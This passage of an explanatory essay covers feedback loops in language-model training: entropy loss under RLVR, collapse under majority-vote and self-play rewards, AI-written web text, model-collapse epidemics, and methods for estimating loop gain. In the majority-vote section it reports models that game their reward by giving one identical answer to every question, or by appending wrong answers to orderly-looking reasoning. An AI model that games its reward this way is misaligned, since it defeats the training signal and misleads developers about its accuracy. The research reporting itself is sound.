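Entropy falls when training rewards tokens that were already likely and rises when it rewards unlikely ones. Correct answers are often the ones a model was already likely to give, so overall RLVR narrows its output. If the model stops sampling a rare correct solution, that solution can no longer earn a reward, much as a word missing from one round's text cannot return in the next. But the fitted curve doesn't prove that falling entropy causes the plateau. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to conflicting findings on this, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other models and training data have produced different patterns.

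The most direct remedy, a reward for entropy, worked poorly in their tests. A small bonus had little effect, a large one made entropy explode, and one in between kept it steady without improving accuracy. They then tried two methods that target the few tokens that contributed most to the fall in entropy, such as those that were both likely and well rewarded. Clip-Cov excludes a random sample of these tokens, equal to 0.02% of all tokens, from each update. KL-Cov penalises changes in the probabilities of the most extreme ones. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

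| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a looser limit on increases | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

The second row refers to GRPO's limits on how far one update can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that the limit for rewarded answers lowers entropy and the limit for penalised answers raises it. Developers can therefore counteract some of the narrowing by setting the two limits separately.

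None of this fully solves the problem. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), an account of practical experience, describes a run with Clip-Cov that did well early on before answer length collapsed. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated, so variety alone was not enough to keep accuracy steady.

### New abilities or better odds

The loss of variety is central to a dispute over whether RLVR teaches a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) describes the main evidence for the second view: the trained model scores higher with one attempt per problem, but the original model scores higher with 256.

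A small drop in the probability of rare solutions can produce this pattern. If a model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training reduces the 1% to 0.1%, single-attempt accuracy hardly changes, but the chance over 256 attempts falls to 23%.

However, a tight length limit can easily distort the comparison. Original models tend to write longer answers, so the limit cuts off more of their answers and can create or hide a crossover. Cui and colleagues think a ceiling exists if entropy runs out, but they attribute it to the narrow output of language models rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

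More recent papers look for ways past the ceiling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the ceiling to problems on which every attempt fails, because these provide no training signal, and argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can extend what the model can solve. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) takes a middle position in its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make".

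A neural network uses the same weights for every problem, but the idea that training only changes the odds of existing answers treats each problem separately, as the rule for selected images did. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, looked at problems outside the training set for which a model's most common answer was wrong. During training, the correct answer became the most common one about three times as often as fresh sampling alone would explain. Practice on some problems had helped with others, so a model may still learn to solve a problem that it never solves in training. RLVR may well add solutions to some problems while causing the model to lose rare solutions to others.

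### Majority votes in place of a verifier

Many tasks have no answer key or tests, so researchers have tried using the model's own judgement instead. In the main experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each problem, and an answer earned a reward if it matched the most common one. On two of three problem sets, peak accuracy was about as high as when the model was trained on true answers. The third set, DAPO, was harder and contained 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy on it rose just as fast at first, but peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at three quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

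The initial rise in accuracy is expected. Suppose the correct answer is the model's most common answer on 60% of problems. The model gives the correct answer 70% of the time on those problems and 20% of the time on the rest, so it is right in half of all attempts. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60% and stops there, because the model now gives a wrong answer every time on the other 40% of problems. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the most common answer to 1, whether or not it is correct.

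In the equation for x, the push now comes from the model itself rather than from outside. It is positive if the model already favours the correct answer and negative if it favours a wrong one, so the loop gain is above 1 and any initial leaning grows.

This explains a plateau at 60% but not a collapse. The model collapsed because it could earn the highest reward by giving the same answer to every question. After the collapse on DAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer each time. Its reward jumped as its accuracy fell. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a similar failure in which the model consistently inserted a wrong answer at the end of largely orderly reasoning.

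Shafayat and colleagues also compared live voting with fixed labels, a kind of comparison that is missing for ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings. They had the original model vote once on every problem and used the stored results as labels throughout training. The labels included the original model's mistakes, but training remained stable and reached accuracy comparable to that of live voting. Training reinforces whatever passes the check, whether the check is an answer key, stored votes or live votes, so the loop has the same sign in all three cases. The collapse occurred only with live votes, which are the one check the model can change as it trains.

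Two other measures helped. Stopping training at the right moment preserved most of the gain, and labelling 1% of the problems was enough to identify that moment. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented the collapse for three passes through the data.

Wilson and colleagues explain why wrong votes do little harm at first. Each training step combines the updates from many problems, so errors that push in unrelated directions mostly cancel out. A problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. In their tests, reversing 30% of the true rewards at random did not change the direction of the overall update, but reversing the same share by a common rule ruined it. The errors from majority votes were about as unrelated as random ones at every stage they examined, though training on true answers still produced a better final model. If a model gave the same answer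 to every question, its errors would share a direction and would not cancel out.

Longer training runs usually fail. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested rewards based on majority votes and on the model's own confidence. In long runs, every model had problems except one that specialised in mathematics. That model remained stable with majority votes but collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for its own confidence. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise found that every reward of this type eventually failed, however carefully the researchers tuned the training.

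### Self-play without an answer key

R-Zero, a self-play system, also has the model write the problems. It starts with two copies of one model, a questioner and a solver. The questioner earns the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers agree, which is meant to indicate a suitably difficult question. The solver then trains on questions with moderate agreement, using its majority answers as the labels.

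In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2% to 49.1% in the third round, then fell to 34.6% by the tenth.

Li and colleagues traced part of the decline to faulty questions, such as those with a missing condition. Faulty questions divide the solver's votes, as hard ones do, so R-Zero treats them as usefully difficult. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5% in five rounds, and only 27.6% of the questions selected for training were valid. Repairing 507 faulty questions in a training set of 1,273 raised the solver's final accuracy from 46.5% to 49.9%.

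The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types grew from 17% of the training questions to 69% in five rounds. R-Zero penalises repetition by comparing wording, so the same problem in different words escaped the penalty. By the tenth round, the solver's majority answer, which served as the label, was correct for only 2% of the valid questions.

Li and colleagues designed a modified system, R-Quest, to prevent this. Before self-play began, they taught the solver to reject faulty questions, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. During self-play, the solver's rejections lowered the questioner's reward, and a frozen copy of the original model checked whether questions repeated the same task. R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9%, in the tenth round. Removing the validity check made accuracy collapse in the later rounds, while removing the repetition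 check caused only a mild decline.

The team stresses that R-Quest needs no stronger model once self-play has started, though it still has help from outside the loop. In every round, the solver reviews some examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled, and the frozen copy stays the same while the solver changes. But the solver's training labels are majority votes, which were correct for 55% of valid questions in the tenth round.

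Other self-play systems get outside information more directly. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the questioner human-written examples. It also describes Absolute Zero, which checks answers by running Python code, and SPICE, which bases questions and answers on a large collection of documents.

Some systems without human labels have levelled off instead of collapsing, at least over a few rounds. The search agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) gained little or nothing after the second round. *RemoteZero* (2026) reports six rounds of improvement in geospatial reasoning, with smaller gains towards the end. Accuracy kept rising when its developers doubled the pool of questions at each stage, so they attribute the earlier plateau mainly to the fixed pool.

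## Many models learning from one web

One developer controls the loop in a self-play system and can inspect the data, change the checks and stop the run. A much larger loop runs through the public web. People publish text that chatbots wrote, companies collect web pages as training data, and their next models write more of what people publish. If one company's models favour a phrase or an opinion, other companies' models can pick it up. Every link in this loop is positive, so one would naively expect all the models to drift together, faster and faster.

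### How much of the web models have written

The Pew Research Center ran an AI detector on English-language pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10% of 10,000 pages from July 2026 showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over one third. In system dynamics terms, the first figure describes the stock of pages and the second is closer to the recent flow.

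The second figure is less certain, because only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date and those pages are not a random sample. But Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure using a different method in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They estimated from Internet Archive data that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of new websites by mid-2025.

Both figures depend on the detector. Pew Research Center's detector scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and Pew counted every page that scored at least 0.2, so some of the 10% contain a good deal of human writing. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them probably by mistake. An error of that size barely affects the 10%, but it matters for government sites, where the detector flagged 0.76% of pages in early 2026, or about five of 669.

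Pew also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector from the same company, Pangram, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. That figure overstates how well they agree, because most pages are easy to classify as human. If the two detectors flagged the same number of pages, Pew's agreement statistics imply that they agreed on fewer than half of the pages that either one flagged. The overall trend is therefore much more reliable than the verdict on any single page.

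AI systems that search the web find a higher share of machine-written pages. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) used a different detector on the pages ChatGPT cited when answering about a thousand questions. The detector classed 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Many of the questions asked for the best products or places, topics that attract marketing copy.

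Pew's word counts give a first hint about whether models' habits are reinforcing themselves. From early 2024 to early 2026, the share of .com pages with signs of AI rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. Over the same period, em dashes roughly doubled in pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But the frequency of a set of words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", stayed at about 26 per 10,000 words. Newer models may use those words less, perhaps because developers responded to complaints, though Pew did not test this.

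### Contamination as an epidemic

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) treats machine-written text as an infection that passes between two populations, collections of text and the models trained on them. A collection counts as contaminated if it contains enough machine-written text to measurably degrade a model. Contaminated models contaminate clean collections, which then contaminate clean models. Collections recover when developers filter them, and models recover when retrained on clean data, but both can become contaminated again.

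The outcome depends on the basic reproduction number, R₀. For a disease, this is the average number of people whom one sick person infects when everyone else is still susceptible. In Wang's model it is

R₀ = √[β_D·β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)·(γ_M + μ_M))]

A small contamination dies out if R₀ is below 1. If R₀ is above 1, contamination spreads until so few clean collections and models remain that new cases no longer outnumber recoveries. The table gives the monthly rates in Wang's baseline scenario.

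| Rate | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| β_D | Models contaminate text | 0.216 | Fitted to six published estimates of AI text, 2023–2025 |
| β_M | Text contaminates models | 0.340 | Estimated retraining frequency times exposure to web data |
| γ_D | Developers clean text | 0.099 | Detector accuracy of about 85%, times a rough 12% of platforms using one |
| γ_M | Developers retrain on clean data | 0.060 | Rough estimate |
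| μ_D, μ_M | Old text and old models drop out of use | 0.02, 0.03 | Assumed |

At these rates, with equal numbers of models and collections, a contaminated model lasts about 11 months and contaminates 2.4 collections. A contaminated collection lasts about 8 months and contaminates 2.9 models. One full circuit, from models to collections and back, therefore multiplies contamination by 6.9. Because the circuit has two steps, R₀ is the square root of 6.9, or 2.62.

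Wang's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios give R₀ values of 1.10 and 6.63, and Wang stresses that none of these numbers is a measurement. Only β_D comes from a fit to data, and the fitting formula adds the assumed rates of cleaning and disuse to the observed growth. Those assumed rates make up more than half of β_D. The data are uncertain too. Wang cites a projection that up to 74% of newly indexed pages may contain AI text, about twice the share that Pew found among recent dated pages. In the optimistic scenario, raising the cleaning rate from 0.20 to 0.25 would bring R₀ below 1.

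Wang's retraining experiment is firmer evidence than the scenarios. In each of seven rounds, a fresh copy of GPT-2 trained on 2,000 texts, some from Wikipedia and the rest from the previous model. The final model's perplexity on real text was:

| Machine-written share of each round's data | Perplexity after seven rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33.5 |
| 25% | 34.4 |
| 50% | 35.9 |
| 75% | 38.6 |
| 100% | 126.9 |

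Even when only one quarter of the text was real, it prevented most of the damage. When half was real, most of the rise came in the first round, although a statistical comparison still favoured slow growth over a plateau.

Wang also tested whether it helps to draw the machine-written text from several models. With no real text, perplexity rose by 85.6 points with five models and 87.6 with one. With half real text, the number of models made no detectable difference. All the models were versions of GPT-2, so these results are weak evidence about a mixture of different companies' models.

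### Who learns from whom

In Wang's equations, every model is equally exposed to every collection. But developers choose their sources, so a deviation may pass easily from one model to another but hardly at all in the other direction. Suppose a deviation of 1 in model A causes one of 1.5 in model B, and a deviation of 1 in B causes one of 0.5 in A. A's deviation comes back after two rounds as 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and dies away, even though one link amplifies it. If the second link strengthens from 0.5 to 0.8, the deviation comes back as 1.2 and grows.

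Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, extend this reasoning to any number of models. They build a matrix from upper limits on the strength of each link and calculate its spectral radius, the factor by which a network with links at those limits would eventually multiply a deviation each round. They prove that if the spectral radius is below 1, the models return to their stable state after any small disturbance. The spectral radius is at least as large as the average gain around any cycle of models, so one strong cycle can remove the guarantee for the whole network. As with a single predictive model, the condition is the same for reinforcing and balancing cycles.

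Adding more models does not by itself make a network unstable. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, proved a similar result for predictive models that jointly change the data they all learn from. If 100 models form a ring and each passes half of its deviation to the next, the spectral radius is 0.5 and retraining converges. An earlier condition combined all the links into one total, which is 5 for this ring, so it could not guarantee convergence.

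A stable network can still make its models more alike. Suppose 20% of one developer's real data has some trait, and 80% of another's does. Each developer trains on equal amounts of its own real data and the other model's output. The first model settles at (20 + 60)/2 = 40% and the second at (80 + 40)/2 = 60%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 20. Each model's output is also closer to an even split, and so more varied, than its developer's real data, which means that studying one model at a time would not reveal the convergence.

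Wei and colleagues tested their theory on four small image generators. More machine-made data worsened image quality in every network, and stronger or denser connections generally made the generators more alike. Generators that trained only on their own output and real images stayed different from one another, but mainly because they were unstable.

When models learn from one another, whether real data prevents collapse depends on which models receive it. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, define collapse as a model's error growing without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. They prove, for linear regression and a wider class of statistical models, that a group of models collapses if its members learn only from one another. An outside model that keeps drawing a fixed share of its data from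 such a group also collapses, even if most of its data is real, because it takes on a fixed share of the group's ever-growing error.

The same theorem also implies that one model with a steady supply of real data can stabilise the whole group, provided that the others learn from it directly or indirectly. Completely closed groups are probably rare on the web, because nearly every large training set contains some human text.

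### Curation that backfires

When a single model trains on outputs that its users selected, each round of selection raises the users' average reward. Zhang and colleagues show how a second model can reverse this. Their argument depends on side effects, which a small invented example can illustrate.

Suppose users of model A select its clearest answers, which are also shorter. Each round, this selection adds one point to A's clarity and one to its brevity. Model B learns from A, and A then trains partly on B's text. B's text passes half of A's brevity back to A but leaves out context, so each point of brevity lowers A's clarity by 0.8 points in the next round.

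| Round | A's brevity | A's clarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.88 | −0.4 |
| Eventually | 2 | −0.6 |

The system is stable, but A ends up less clear than it would without selection. A developer who checked after one round would conclude that selection was working.

Zhang and colleagues' worked example, with a text model and an image model, has a similar reversal. With their numbers, however, one part of the loop has a gain of about −1.6, so the models would swing more widely around the stable point they analyse with each round of retraining and never reach it.

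Their experiment trained two image generators on each other's output, and the pair did settle. One generator's simulated users preferred warm colours, and the other's preferred cool colours. They then increased the selected share of the warm generator's training data from 50% to 60%, which also reduced the share of real images from 50% to 40%. This made the warm generator's output suit its users better when no more than 30% of its machine-made images came from the cool generator, and worse when the share was larger. As with a single model, enough real data in every round guarantees that the pair converges, but not that users will like the result.

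### Answers built on a model's own pages

All these loops need retraining, which can take months. But a chatbot that searches the web can be influenced by its own writing without retraining, as soon as someone publishes it and a search engine finds the page. Adding search results to a model's prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Druck and Smith, of the company Graphite, simulated this loop with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They started each question with real web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In each round, the model wrote ten answers from its sources, then expanded one or more of them into online articles that could serve as sources in the next round. For questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", they counted the answers as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same people or things. For more general questions,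 the test was whether every pair of answers they sampled said essentially the same thing.

By this standard, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. The table shows the results for 101 questions of the first kind, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Chat.

| What happened in each round | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| New articles replaced all the sources | 3% | 88% |
| One new article replaced one source | 3% | 88% |
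| One new article joined a pool that the model searched | 2% | 77% |

After the model's own article had replaced just one source, 23% of the questions had already collapsed, compared with 29% when its articles had replaced every source. The models cited these articles at a rate of 38.9%, compared with 7.4% for human-written pages and 9.4% for other AI-generated ones. Among sources with top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the gap was smaller, at 38.2% to 13.3%. Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own writing, but they could not tell whether the cause was its style or its content. They also did not test whether a model favours another model's articles in the same way.

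Which answers survived depended partly on chance. Nine runs of the Twitch question ended with different lists of streamers. Even names that had appeared in all ten original answers disappeared 7–10% of the time. This resembles the random loss of gene variants in a small population, and the models' preference for their own articles speeds up the loss of answers.

The simulation makes collapse easier than it would be on the real web. No new human-written pages appeared during it, and each article answered exactly the question that the model would face again. In two of the three designs, the model was certain to read its own articles. The overall figure includes some questions that had collapsed before the loop began, up to 32% in one set of general questions. Collapse here means that answers became uniform, and the study did not measure whether the final answers were less accurate.

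About 40% of the real pages at the start were AI-generated, yet only 3% of the questions in the table had uniform answers. This is some evidence that a widespread collapse has not already happened. Druck and Smith do not claim to have shown that the loop operates in real search. An obvious next test would be to add human-written pages at a realistic rate and see how many it takes to keep the answers varied.

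### Why frontier models have kept improving

The most capable models kept improving through 2026 while machine-written text spread. If the web were a high-gain runaway loop, some sign of trouble would probably have appeared by now.

Dilution by human text is the best-supported explanation. The loop gain in Hardt's formula equals the machine-written share of the training data. The gain would be about 0.1 for a developer who trained on a random sample of the July 2026 web, and about 0.35 for one who used only dated pages from after ChatGPT's release. If every model added the same new bias in each round, that bias would build up to only 1.1 times its original size in the first case and 1.5 times in the second. Wang's GPT-2 results fit this pattern. Developers can also limit random errors by continuing to use text they collected before 2022.

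These gains are rough estimates. They treat all machine-written pages as having the same fault, which probably makes the estimates too high. But they leave out the synthetic data that developers add deliberately, as Microsoft did on a large scale for its Phi-3 models.

Filtering could lower the gain further, but the leading developers publish little about how much machine-written text they remove. In Wang's model, R₀ is more sensitive to the cleaning rate than to any other rate, though that ranking depends on the assumed ranges. Pangram's two detectors disagreed about so many of the flagged pages that any filter would probably miss much machine-written text or discard much human writing.

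The evidence for human editing is indirect. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant fall in factual accuracy as AI text spread. This could be because people corrected errors before publishing, or because the models made few errors to begin with. But the study also found that texts had become less varied in meaning. Editing may do little to prevent this, because a writer who asks a chatbot for the best films and then rewords its list still publishes the chatbot's choices.

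Experiments provide strong evidence that training with verifiers improves models at mathematics and programming. Verifiers don't depend on the state of the web, so models can improve at these tasks even if their general training data gets worse. Better mathematics scores are therefore weak evidence about whether models' prose or opinions are narrowing.

No single developer can see or control the whole loop. A company can inspect its own training data, but it can't reliably tell which model wrote a web page or what that model was trained on. Its own tests may also miss changes in its model. When Zhang and colleagues trained a summarising model and a paraphrasing model entirely on each other's data, each model's score on its own task hardly changed, but its behaviour on the other model's kind of text did. A company that filters its data protects its own next model, but its competitors still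 learn from the unfiltered web. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that when the spectral radius is above 1, there are networks in which no retraining method helps if each developer can use only its own local information. In those networks, the developers' combined losses keep growing with each round.

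## Measuring loop strength in a large model

A developer who has kept several generations of a model can try to estimate the loop gain from them. In the retraining equation, x(next) = s + b·x, subtracting one round from the next removes the constant s, so each change is b times the change before it. Hardt uses this to recover the gain from three successive models:

b = (third − second)/(second − first)

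Suppose a trait appears in 10% of the first model's outputs, 16% of the second's and 19% of the third's. The changes are 6 points and 3 points, so the gain is 0.5. At that gain, later changes of 1.5, 0.75 and so on add up to another 3 points, so the trait should settle at 22%. If the second change had been 9 points, the gain would be 1.5 and the trait would be running away. A developer could in principle stop after two retrainings and calculate the rest, without waiting for the loop to settle.

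### What spoils the estimate

Sampling error is the most ordinary problem. If the developer checks 1,000 outputs from each model, readings of 10%, 16% and 19% are compatible with any gain from about 0 to 1.7. With 10,000 outputs each, the range narrows to about 0.3 to 0.8, which rules out runaway drift but leaves the final level uncertain. For example, if the second change were 4.8 points instead of 3, the gain would be 0.8 and the trait would settle at 40% instead of 22%.

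Measurement error can also make a settled reinforcing loop look like a balancing one. Once the trait stops moving, the measured changes consist only of errors, and a reading that is too high appears as a rise followed by a fall. Pooled over many rounds, these errors give an estimated gain of about −0.5.

The formula also assumes that s and b stay the same. A new training recipe can be mistaken for feedback, as with the ChatGPT updates. If the gain is 0.5 but s rises from 11 to 17 before the third model, that model shows the trait in 25% of its outputs and the estimated gain is 1.5, although the trait will settle at 34%. A change in users can also inflate the estimate. If s stays at 11 but users become more responsive and raise the gain from 0.5 to 0.8, the third model reaches 23.8% and the formula gives 1.3.

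Three models give only one ratio, which isn't enough to detect such an error. A fourth model would provide a check, because a constant gain of 0.5 predicts 20.5%.

The estimated gain also depends on the scale used. In percentages, the series 10%, 16%, 25% has a gain of 1.5, which would put the trait above 100% within four more rounds if it stayed constant. In log odds, the same series climbs in nearly equal steps, with a gain of about 1.04. Users who always favour the trait by about 1.7 to 1 would produce that pattern. Hardt shows that for yes-or-no outcomes the retraining equation can hold exactly in log odds while the percentages follow a curve. The two scales give similar predictions for the next model (38.5% and 37%) but differ more for the one after (59% and 52%).

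A paired experiment would avoid several of these problems. Hardt proves that when two models go through the same retraining, each round multiplies the gap between them by that round's gain, whatever happens to s. A developer could take two versions of a model, one showing the trait in 10% of outputs and the other in 14%, collect data from each, and train a successor on each dataset with the same recipe. If the successors show the trait in 16% and 18% of outputs, the gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2, so the gain is 0.5. Hardt uses the result only to prove convergence. The experiment would require a second training run and two comparable groups of users.

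### One gain for each trait

A large model has many traits, and each can have its own gain. If two traits have gains of 0.5 and 1.2, the second trait's deviation grows sixfold in ten rounds, even though the average gain of 0.85 looks safe. The last column of the table shows Hardt's formula for several traits at once, which weights each trait's ratio by the square of its earlier change.

| Round | Deviation, gain 0.5 | Deviation, gain 1.2 | Average deviation | Gain estimated from the last three models |
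|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.85 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.73 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 2.07 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 6.19 | 3.10 | 1.20 |

The early estimates mostly reflect the fading trait, because it changes fastest. By the time the estimate passes 1, the other trait's deviation has doubled.

Traits also influence one another. Suppose warmth and agreement each have a gain of 0.7, and a deviation of 1 in either also adds 0.4 to the other in the next round. If both start one point too high, both reach 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 after one round and 1.21 after two. They keep growing, although each would shrink without the other's influence. The gain is now a matrix with a row and a column for each trait. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which certain combinations of deviations grow or shrink each round while keeping their proportions.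 Here the eigenvalue is 1.1 when warmth and agreement deviate equally in the same direction, and 0.3 when they deviate equally in opposite directions. As with networks of models, retraining settles from every starting point only if the spectral radius, here the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues, is below 1.

Polarity does matter in this example. If warmth raised agreement but agreement lowered warmth, with the same strengths as before, the loop through both traits would be balancing. The eigenvalues would have a magnitude of about 0.81, and the deviations would oscillate as they faded.

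Measuring the whole matrix takes far more data than measuring one gain. Hardt notes that it requires a set of independent changes, one for each trait. For 100 traits, that means at least 102 successive models. Even that may not be enough, because changes within a single series tend to line up with the dominant combination and so may not be independent enough. Someone also has to choose the traits, and could easily leave out something as odd as goblins. A habit that spreads through unrelated data would do so through links that no list of visible traits includes.

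### Tools for finding the dominant loop

System dynamicists have worked on this problem for about forty years in their own models, which can contain thousands of loops. One approach, eigenvalue elasticity analysis, measures how much an eigenvalue changes when a single loop weakens slightly. In the example of warmth and agreement, weakening warmth's own loop by 10% lowers the eigenvalue of 1.1 by 3.0%, while weakening the loop through both traits by 10% lowers it by 1.9%. A developer who could weaken either loop by the same percentage should therefore start with warmth's own loop.

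In *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019) object that this analysis is mathematically demanding and that current versions need smooth equations. In one case they cite, a modeller had to remove a stock and rewrite some equations, which changed the simulation.

Their alternative, Loops That Matter, gives every causal link a score at each moment of a simulation. The score's size is the change that one input alone would have caused, divided by the actual change, and its sign is the link's polarity. Multiplying the scores around a loop gives the loop's score. Suppose user approval alone would have raised the share of agreeable answers by 5 points and the primary reward alone would have lowered it by 2, for a net rise of 3. The two links score 5/3 and −2/3. If all the other links score 1, the approval loop accounts for five sevenths of the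 total, ignoring signs. Schoenberg and colleagues call a loop dominant if it explains at least half of the change across all the model's stocks in a chosen period, so the approval loop is dominant here.

The method works on ordinary simulation output, including output from models that change in discrete steps. But a link from a quantity that isn't changing scores zero, so the scores can't identify a loop that is at rest but would run away after a small push.

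Both methods need the system as a set of equations that a computer can evaluate. Engineers have exact equations for how training updates a language model's weights, but those equations have no variables for warmth or users' approval, and nobody has equations that connect such quantities. Finding out what approval alone would have changed would require another training run for that one link. *Loops that Matter*, a doctoral thesis (Schoenberg, 2020), also describes a neural network that infers the equations of a feedback system from data. This might help in principle, but a few generations of a chatbot probably provide far too little data.

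### The learner's own bias as a destination

Even a perfect measurement of polarity is not enough to predict where a drifting model ends up. Research on how languages evolve partly answers that question. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses a chain in which each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's utterances and then produces utterances for the next. All learners have the same prior, which is the probability they assign to each possible language before hearing any data. Each learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities.

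They proved that the chance of finding a given language in the chain converges to its prior probability, whatever the starting language. The original data enters only once, while the prior acts in every generation.

Their example with two languages, A and B, shows how this relates to loop gain. Suppose a learner who hears A acquires B 10% of the time, and one who hears B acquires A 30% of the time. Across many chains, the share speaking A then follows

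share(next) = 0.3 + 0.6 × share

This is the retraining equation with a gain of 0.6, and the share settles at 75%. The constant 0.3 comes from the learners' bias instead of from outside data. If the learners heard more data and made a tenth as many mistakes, the gain would be 0.96 and the share would take 17 rounds instead of one or two to cover half the distance to 75%, but it would still settle there. Swapping the two error rates would move the end point to 25% without changing the gain or the polarity.

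The chain may take much longer to lose the influence of its starting point when there are many features to learn. An analysis listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography proves that, for n yes-or-no features, the number of generations needed grows no faster than n log n. By that bound, a chain with 1,000 features could take 300 times as long as one with 10.

The result changes if learners always choose the most probable language. Suppose the prior gives language A an 80% probability, each learner hears one utterance, and a quarter of utterances are wrong. An utterance that points to B is too weak to outweigh the prior, so every learner chooses A. The chain ends at 100% A, compared with 80% for learners who choose each language at random according to its posterior probability. A low sampling temperature exaggerates a language model's preferences in a similar way.

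The theorem also fails if the chain can enter a state it never leaves, which Griffiths and Kalish call a sink. A chain with several sinks ends in one of them, and the starting point affects which one. The word-frequency model of collapse has sinks because a word that reaches zero probability never returns.

### Do language models return to a prior?

Applying this theory to a language model requires knowing the model's prior. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) infer a prior from the probabilities a model gives to its answers. In one test, they gave small models random strings of letters and asked how far along the alphabet the letters had been shifted. Nothing in the strings favoured any answer, but each model had its own clear preferences. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell treat the prior as a summary of the model's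 behaviour, not as something stored inside it. They did not test whether the prior predicts where retraining leads.

A retraining experiment gives the idea some support. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models through ten generations. Each generation started from the same base model, which therefore served as the prior, and trained on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. Among other things, they measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures.

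| Llama 2's starting text | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Artificially regular text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The gap between the two runs shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, as the theory predicts. But the score for ordinary text fell by 0.07 over the last three generations, so generation 10 was probably not the end point. The models also sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with truncation, which is between random sampling and always picking the most likely token.

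The same experiment shows that an early estimate of the gain can be badly wrong. The score for ordinary text rose by about 0.02 per generation for three generations, which suggested a gain near 1 and a steady rise, but then it fell. A single number that follows the retraining equation with a fixed positive gain never reverses direction, so either other traits were influencing this one or its gain was changing. Other traits changed at different speeds. Rhetorical questions and similar constructions survived for 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns.

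When Guo and colleagues kept the 70% of passages that a larger model scored highest, the structure score was 0.48 after ten generations, compared with 0.33 when they kept a random 70%. The base model's bias alone is therefore not enough to predict where a filtered loop will end.

### Telephone games with fixed models

Repeated generation can pull text towards an end state without any retraining. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts along chains of 50 calls to a language model. At each step, the model rephrased the text, took inspiration from it or continued it. The team used six models and 20 starting texts, and measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

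For each trait, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 steps from the starting value. A slope of 0 means all the texts end up alike, and a slope of 1 means the differences between them persist. The resting point is the line's intercept divided by one minus its slope, the same formula as s/(1 − b), with the whole chain counted as one round. A slope of 0.5 over 50 steps corresponds to a gain of about 0.986 per step, so a weak pull barely visible in one answer can still halve the original differences.

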